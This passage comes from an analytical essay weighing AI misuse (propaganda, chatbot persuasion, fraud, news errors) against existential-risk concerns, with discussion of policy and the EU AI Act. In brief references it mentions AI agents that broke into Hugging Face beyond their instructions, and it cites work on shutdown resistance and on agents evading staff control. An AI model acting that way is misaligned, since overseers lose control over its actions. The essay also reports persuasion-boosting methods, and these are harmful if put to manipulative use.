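Operations reached a wider audience when news sites published their articles. OpenAI describes a campaign in Argentina whose Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and whose posts got fewer than ten reactions each, though regional news sites seem to have published some of its articles. A Russian-linked campaign placed long articles on African news sites, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who doesn't seem to exist. OpenAI rated both campaigns at the low end of category 4 because their articles had reached mainstream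 news sites.

Russian state media already have an audience. Anthropic found four people who used Claude to write and edit material for outlets including Sputnik and RT. The material ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast. One of the four, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

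These outlets would have broadcast propaganda anyway, so the harm that AI added is smaller than the harm the propaganda did. This is clearer in a case where a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and its operators also used AI models that ran on their own computers.

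The companies' reports are probably skewed, though it isn't clear in which direction. Each company sees only what people do with its own models, and the most careful operators may escape detection. But Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and even these mostly had little visible reach. Neither company measured whether anybody changed their vote.

### Persuasion by conversation

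Chatbots are a stronger argument against the sceptics than fake articles are, because they can answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking with one of 19 models for an average of about nine minutes. The researchers told the models which side to argue, and the conversations covered 707 issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

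The researchers also studied what makes a model more persuasive. The table shows how much several changes added to the average shift in opinion.

| Change | Added shift (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
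| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Personalised propaganda, which many people fear most, made little difference. More worryingly, the second model helped a Llama model with 8 billion parameters become about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A determined propagandist could run a model of that size without any company's permission, so a refusal by ChatGPT or Claude wouldn't stop them.

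*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with skilled people. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. They also ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the most persuasive, and hired canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

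| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They wrote more and made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant. None of the 275 people tested was more persuasive than the AI models were on average.

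The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. So the models could outdo a world champion by giving more arguments, even if the arguments were no better. Giving that many arguments takes fluency and a good memory, and Lu and colleagues never denied that LLMs have both.

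An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found no such advantage. It compared Claude chatbots with videos made by people, including real campaign advertisements, and found them about equally persuasive. The chatbots ran on older models and were told to build rapport and listen. In the first experiment, the chatbot typically wrote 258 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the later models wrote in a single reply. If people are persuaded by the volume of information, the two studies don't really conflict.

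The debaters might have come closer to matching the model in ordinary life. They weren't allowed to paste in prepared text, which any campaign could do, and all the conversations were in writing between strangers. A friend talking in person may well be more persuasive than either the debaters or the model.

### What persuasion does to accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

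The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims seem more like a by-product of the model saying a lot. A campaign could therefore spread misinformation without meaning to, by asking a model to make the strongest factual case it can.

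The people being persuaded didn't seem to notice false claims. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned something about as often from false claims as from true ones. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, which suggests that accuracy depends a good deal on the developer.

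Language models' ability to persuade can also be used to correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 study in *Science* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which found that conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and that the effect lasted through two months of follow-up. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that LLMs can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether conversations with AI leave the public better or worse informed therefore depends on who sets up the chatbots and what people would otherwise have read or heard.

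### How long the effect lasts, and what people do

Most of the persuasive effect of a conversation fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with the debaters, the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation in January would probably have little effect on an election in November, though nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

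Opinions are also an unreliable guide to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Prompting a model to supply facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight prompts at getting people to sign.

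The effect on signing was also greatest among people who already agreed with the petition, while opinions changed most among those who didn't. So a propagandist might achieve more by getting supporters to act than by converting opponents. Experiments that measure only opinions, as most do, would largely miss this.

Models can also persuade people to give away small sums. In the expert study, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. Those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, while those who talked with professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are small requests, and the researchers had paid everyone to take part.

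### From one conversation to an election

Getting people to talk to a political chatbot is difficult. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 for a conversation with one. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ads, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose a country has 10 million voters and a campaign wants to increase support for one policy. The calculation uses the increases from Chen and colleagues' first experiment, which were 13 percentage points immediately after a conversation and 5 points about five weeks later. In the first case, half the voters see an advertisement like the one on Meta and respond at the same rate. In the second, a tenth of all voters, an invented share, have one persuasive conversation with a chatbot they already use.

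| | Recruited by advertisements | Through a chatbot already in use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Voters who have the conversation | 44,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Extra supporters immediately | 5,700 | 130,000 |
| Extra supporters after five weeks | 2,200 | 50,000 |
| Share of all voters after five weeks | 0.02% | 0.5% |

Persuasion per conversation is the same in both columns, but the results differ more than twentyfold. Both results are probably too high, because people who agree to take a paid survey may be easier to persuade than most voters, and someone who changes their mind about one policy may still vote as before. A rival campaign could also use chatbots to argue the other side. Still, an effect of half a per cent could decide a very close election, so the sceptics' case depends on such conversations remaining rare.

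Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns reportedly now use AI to exchange text messages with voters. A company that controlled a popular chatbot, or somebody who could secretly influence its answers, wouldn't need to recruit people to talk to it. This would be a different danger from the fake articles that Tayyar Madabushi describes, and probably a greater one.

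Chen and colleagues also estimated that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each person persuaded by a chatbot and $100 for each person persuaded by video advertisements. This comparison favours chatbots because they assumed that chatbots would work as well in real life as in the experiment, but that advertisements would have only 1% of their experimental effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the cost of advertising to about $7 per person. Chen and colleagues call their figure for advertising conservative and conclude that chatbots didn't yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods. Using the median estimate would strengthen that conclusion, at least for the models of early 2025.

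### Errors nobody asked for

A model's own mistakes don't need to find an audience, because they appear in answers to people's questions. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest tests of such mistakes. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and other members in 18 countries. Journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. According to the accompanying BBC/EBU guide, they evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025.

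The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem and 81% had a problem of some kind. The most common fault was poor sourcing, such as attributing a claim to a news outlet that hadn't made it. ASIS International reported sourcing problems in 31% of answers, so the 45% figure isn't the share of answers that were false. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reported that about 20% contained invented or outdated details.

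Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other three assistants had them in less than 25%. If weak reasoning were the main cause, the four would probably have had more similar rates, since all of them ran on leading models. The difference probably has more to do with how each product searches for and cites articles. Better reasoning should help a model detect an outdated article, but it can't make up for a search that finds the wrong one.

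The assistants seemed to be improving. In a BBC test published in February 2025, 51% of answers had significant problems, compared with 37% in what ASIS International presents as the equivalent part of the later study. All the models were from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be considerably lower now.

The journalists judged the answers and didn't measure what readers came to believe. Their test therefore can't show whether people who don't know what to trust will end up trusting nothing, as the EBU's deputy director general, quoted in MediaPost, fears. Few people used assistants for news at the time. A 2025 survey by the Reuters Institute put the share at 7% of people who get news online, and 15% of those under 25.

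### Phishing and fraud

Fraud takes far less persuasion than swaying an election. A propagandist has to persuade thousands of people to vote the same way before election day, while a fraudster can make a living from a few victims and keeps their money even if they realise the next morning that they were deceived.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that one in 10,000 people who receive a message pays $1,000. The fraudster then earns 10 cents per message on average, and the scheme is profitable if each message costs less than that to send and follow up. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents in computing costs for a whole chatbot conversation. At that price, a fraudster can afford to pursue targets who would not have been worth a person's time.

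OpenAI describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a romance scam on young men in Indonesia. The fraudsters advertised a fake dating agency on social media and used an AI chatbot as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators then took over on Telegram, used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages, and pressed the men to pay for a series of "tasks". The fraudsters also had ChatGPT write daily reports that estimated how much they could take from each man at the end of the scam.

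The scammers' own messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason that people responded. It isn't clear how much AI helped the scammers, since romance scams are much older than chatbots. For the same reason, a national total for fraud losses wouldn't by itself show how much AI had added.

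In a second scheme, fraudsters posed as lawyers who could recover money that people had lost to earlier scams, and asked victims to pay fees in advance. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages and make them sound like a lawyer's, but also to make fake bar association cards. The FBI warned that the scheme targeted vulnerable people, especially the elderly. The model supplied fluent, official-sounding English that used to be harder for a foreign fraudster to produce. Tayyar Madabushi is right that people can no longer treat good writing as a sign of authority.

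Automation can go further in phishing. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to choose and register web addresses, set up the servers, send the phishing emails and check which ones had worked. People stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. The group took email records from at least eight organisations, partly by tricking people into approving a sign-in. The case shows how much labour the group saved, but Anthropic doesn't report what share of recipients fell for the emails, so it's unclear whether they were more convincing than ones written by a person.

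### Which harms grow with capability

Better models will probably add little to the harm from fake articles. The text was already good enough in 2024, and the main limit now is how many people see it. Persuasion in conversation has more room to grow. The 2025 estimate of 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computation implies slow gains from size alone, but the larger gains from training could come at any size. People can read only so much, which may eventually limit an advantage that depends on the volume of information.

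The harms that depend on labour should grow fastest. An agent that can find targets, keep up hundreds of conversations, replace blocked accounts and change its approach when one fails does work that fraudsters and propaganda offices would otherwise need staff for. This work takes planning over many steps, so P1 would limit this kind of misuse if it were true of agents. Fraud and phishing are likely to benefit more than propaganda, because extra labour helps fraudsters find more victims but doesn't necessarily help propagandists get voters' attention.

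Errors in answers about the news should become less frequent as models improve, but the number of people who receive one could still rise. In the BBC's comparison, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. With a drop of that size, the total number of such answers increases if people ask more than about 38% more questions. People may also miss more of the remaining mistakes, since they tend to check an assistant less when it is usually right.

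## Does concern about existential risk draw attention away from misuse?

A government can address existential risk and still prosecute fraud, so C2 depends on whether concern about existential risk has diverted attention, money or legislation that would otherwise have gone to misuse. In his blog, Tayyar Madabushi says only that a focus on unproven dangers "could" divert attention from present ones. In the University of Bath announcement, he says that it does, and that portraying LLMs as a threat also prevents people from adopting and developing them widely.

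The AI researcher Timnit Gebru had made the distraction argument before him. At a digital rights conference in June 2023, she called ascribing agency to a tool "a diversion tactic", as Ryan-Mosley reported in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks* (2023). She said the people who talked this way had put billions of dollars into AI companies. She and her co-authors had already criticised the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded. They said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

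*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial published that same month, argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also argued that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

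El Louadi argues that talk of existential risk is an ideological distraction from the power of companies that collect data about people's behaviour. In this he follows Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, who popularized the term "surveillance capitalism". In his view, policymakers waste effort on governing systems that nobody has built, the largest companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid a future apocalypse.

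These critics agree that fear of existential risk is a distraction, but they disagree about its effects. Tayyar Madabushi thinks it holds AI back, while Nature's editors think it attracts investment. Both could be right, since a warning that frightens a hospital manager might excite an investor. But the two views suggest different policies. Tayyar Madabushi wants people to keep deploying LLMs, while Gebru wants the law to hold companies responsible for what their products generate.

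They also have different neglected harms in mind. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's 2023 article in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, wage theft, and discrimination in housing and health care. Most of these aren't misuse, because nobody has to intend the harm. A government that followed C2 and concentrated on fake news could neglect these harms just as badly.

### The premises of the argument

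Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from press articles and blog posts. Its premises are that talk of existential risk has four effects and that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
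|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes; funding for generative AI nearly octupled to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and promote self-regulation | Partly; many academics and others take part | More likely their existing power and money | It could |
| AI companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics | Somewhat, if they played down present harms |
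| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not | The evidence suggests otherwise | In principle |

Their answer on executives is fairly persuasive. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and a company that warns of extinction invites regulation. The evidence on how companies steer debate is thinner. It consists of two episodes, too few to show how the whole industry talks about risk: Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and a complaint alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators.

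Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention isn't always zero-sum. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but do little to prevent a catastrophe. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter that Gebru criticised, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

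Their conclusion doesn't rule out distraction. They point out that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, judging by Google searches and continued funding for organisations in the field, but interest in AI as a whole was also growing. If coverage of AI grew tenfold while the share about present harms fell from 80% to 40%, coverage of those harms would still have grown fivefold. A critic could say coverage of present harms should have grown tenfold, and a defender could reply that the warnings about extinction brought in some of the new readers.

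### Survey experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less worried about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone would differ less between the groups.

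The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks. The last column gives p-values corrected for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

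| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
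| Impact if they occur (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Judging by its uncorrected p-value, the third experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect of this kind is unlikely.

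The title is still a little stronger than the results, since Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Participants read a few headlines once, while the public has heard such warnings for years. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give every risk a 10, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to choose among the risks.

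*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, likewise presents the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but describes the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' agendas as an open question. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

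### What institutions did

Legislation provides some evidence about whether concern about existential risk draws institutions' attention away from misuse. Tayyar Madabushi lists California's "AI safety law" among the actions that fear of an existential threat helped bring about. But as Swoboda and colleagues report, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill that best fits this description, while signing several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. In 2025, he signed a narrower law on the most capable models and a law on companion chatbots within weeks of each other. President Biden's executive order, another of Tayyar Madabushi's examples, also dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. Donald Trump later revoked the whole order, including its measures against these present harms.

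The pause letter is a similar case. Gebru and her co-authors said it addressed none of the ongoing harms they listed, yet they agreed with its recommendation of watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media. They may be right that "AI hype" overshadowed this recommendation, since newspapers mostly reported the pause. But anyone who followed the letter's advice would also have acted against fake images.

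The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) around the Bletchley Park summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its new remit included fraud and other crimes, and its researchers have since helped produce some of the best evidence on political persuasion by chatbots. An institution that grew out of concern about catastrophe thus came to do more about misuse. But the government also said the institute would not focus on bias. That exclusion is probably better evidence for Gebru's version of the distraction argument than for Tayyar Madabushi's, although the government's stated reason was national security, not extinction.

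*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. The committee gave priority to cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. It considered catastrophic risks less likely but did not rule them out, partly because nobody has reliable early-warning indicators.

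Experts don't seem to have lost interest in misinformation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts each picked the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyber attacks came first, picked by 26.8% of the experts. Disinformation and influence was picked by 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities by 21.6%, both well above the 12.5% that each risk would have got if all had been equally popular. The survey doesn't show how the experts divided their working time.

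Worry about extinction may even give campaigners a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They found that people became more concerned when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues more simply that urgent harms should come first because researchers have limited resources. This argument holds even if nobody has been distracted, since a grant that pays for a study of shutdown resistance can't also pay for a study of romance scams. Nobody seems to have measured how much money has moved from one subject to the other, or what funders would have done if the warnings about extinction had never become popular.

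### Remedies for one problem or both

The two concerns compete less if the same measures address both. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article for TIME, Brauner and Chan argue that work on AI's present problems could help prevent extinction, but this is true of only some remedies.

| Remedy | Against misuse | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Spreads warnings about new methods of fraud or hacking | Spreads warnings about agents that exceed their instructions |
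| Outside audits | Test safeguards against malicious users | Test whether staff can detect and stop an agent |
| Security against theft | Stops criminals from running a stolen model without safeguards | Keeps the model on servers that its developer can switch off |
| Evaluation before release | Measures what a malicious user could do with the model | Measures what an agent can do and whether it keeps within limits |
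| Content labelling | Helps people recognise synthetic media | Little help |
| Platform rules | Limit how far false stories spread | Little help |
| Limits on agents' autonomy | Little help if a criminal runs the agent | Prevent or delay unauthorised actions |

Incident reporting can help in both kinds of case described earlier. After Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, other companies could look for the same pattern among their own users. OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If they had been required to report it to someone outside the company, that person might have questioned the decision to let the run continue.

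Limits on autonomy work differently because they depend on the person in charge. If an agent must ask before it contacts an outside server, an honest supervisor can refuse, but a fraudster would approve every request.

Even the shared remedies need separate work for each problem. A test of whether a model will write a phishing email doesn't measure whether it will let people shut it down, so an evaluation team with a fixed budget still has to divide its time. For both problems, though, the team can use the same access to models, technical staff and legal power to demand answers, which a government would otherwise have to pay for twice.

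### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates general-purpose models and requires people to disclose deepfakes. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, dealt mainly with present uses of AI and already included the deepfake rule. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models during later negotiations and kept the deepfake rule, so in this case attention to powerful models did not displace a measure against misinformation.

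The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

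A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the duties on systemic risk. It lists four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A developer who follows the code therefore uses the same process to examine whether a model could escape control and whether someone could use it to manipulate voters.

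The Act's transparency duties target deception. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties began to apply in August 2026, though companies got a few extra months to mark the output of generators already on the market. As of late 2026, it is too early to know how well the duties work.

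A propagandist could avoid much of this by using a small model. The usual estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. The small Llama model that Hackenburg and colleagues made so persuasive was about that size. Its developer wouldn't normally have to assess it for harmful manipulation, and someone who wanted to deceive voters would be unlikely to label the model's messages.

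This gap supports Tayyar Madabushi's recommendation to act on distribution as well. He suggests that social media platforms could make posts less visible unless verified sources support them, though he acknowledges the difficulties for free speech and markets. He also wants to teach the public that fluent writing is not a sign of authority. In the EU, a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. These measures would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

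### Small harms that add up

Misuse and other ordinary harms might together produce an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her examples of these disruptions include misinformation, manipulation, cyber attacks, surveillance and job losses.

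For example, years of forged recordings might leave people unwilling to believe officials, and repeated attacks on banks and hospitals might use up their money and staff reserves. If a severe epidemic then arrived, people might ignore health advice, and hospitals that would once have coped might fail. The final shock need not involve AI. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, the economy can keep working while people lose their influence over it.

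*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a more modest version of the argument, that AI's present harms could worsen other existential risks. It does not claim that these harms alone would cause a collapse.

The accumulative hypothesis complicates both sides of the distraction argument. If it is true, Gebru's concerns overlap with those of people who fear extinction, and work on misinformation also reduces existential risk. But C1 could then be false even if LLMs can't reason, because the harms that C2 warns about could themselves lead to catastrophe. Tayyar Madabushi, who says that fake news gravely threatens democracies everywhere, can't easily rule this out.

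Kasirzadeh defends the hypothesis as a serious possibility and leaves others to set the critical thresholds. Without a threshold, the hypothesis is hard to test, and almost any harm could pass as a contribution to collapse. Societies also repair themselves. Banks improve their security after an attack, and voters may learn to distrust recordings. Most research on misinformation so far has found small and short-lived effects, which give little reason to think that misinformation is building up towards collapse. However, harms that weaken several systems at once could be worse than studies of each would suggest.

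### Priorities if the first conclusion is uncertain

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price replies to the Nature editorial with a rule from risk management. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. For AI that threatens the whole species, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

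The comparison is loose, because a flight is a repeated event and the development of AI isn't. But someone who is 99% sure of C1 still leaves a 1% chance that LLMs pose an existential threat, which is 100,000 times Price's limit. Evidence that makes C1 probable may therefore still be far too weak to justify ignoring the threat. Price anticipates the objection that this reasoning would require us to take any invented disaster seriously, and answers that the probabilities experts give for a disaster caused by AI are not tiny.

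Taking a risk seriously doesn't settle how much to spend on it. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 lives on average, but spending on a programme saves no one if nobody knows how to reduce the risk. El Louadi's claim that policymakers can't design rules for systems that don't exist is therefore a better objection than the claim that existential risk distracts from misuse. It applies poorly to incident reporting and security, though, because these deal with systems that companies already run.

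In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society as earlier general technologies did. In a presentation of the same name, Narayanan puts its transformative effects decades away. Both accept that the future is uncertain but respond differently, recommending policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For instance, banks that check unusual payments by phone are protected whether a person or an AI agent wrote the fraudulent request.

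Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures justified by the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI, because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that this reasoning doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe by controlling it without also aligning its goals with their own. If the group is right, resilience built up over decades would come too late.

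Both sides have reason to support incident reporting and evaluation before release, which produce evidence about which forecast is more accurate and help against misuse in the meantime. They would still disagree about halting the training of more powerful models. A halt could be justified if advanced AI is close and hard to control, but it would do little about fraud with models that criminals already have.
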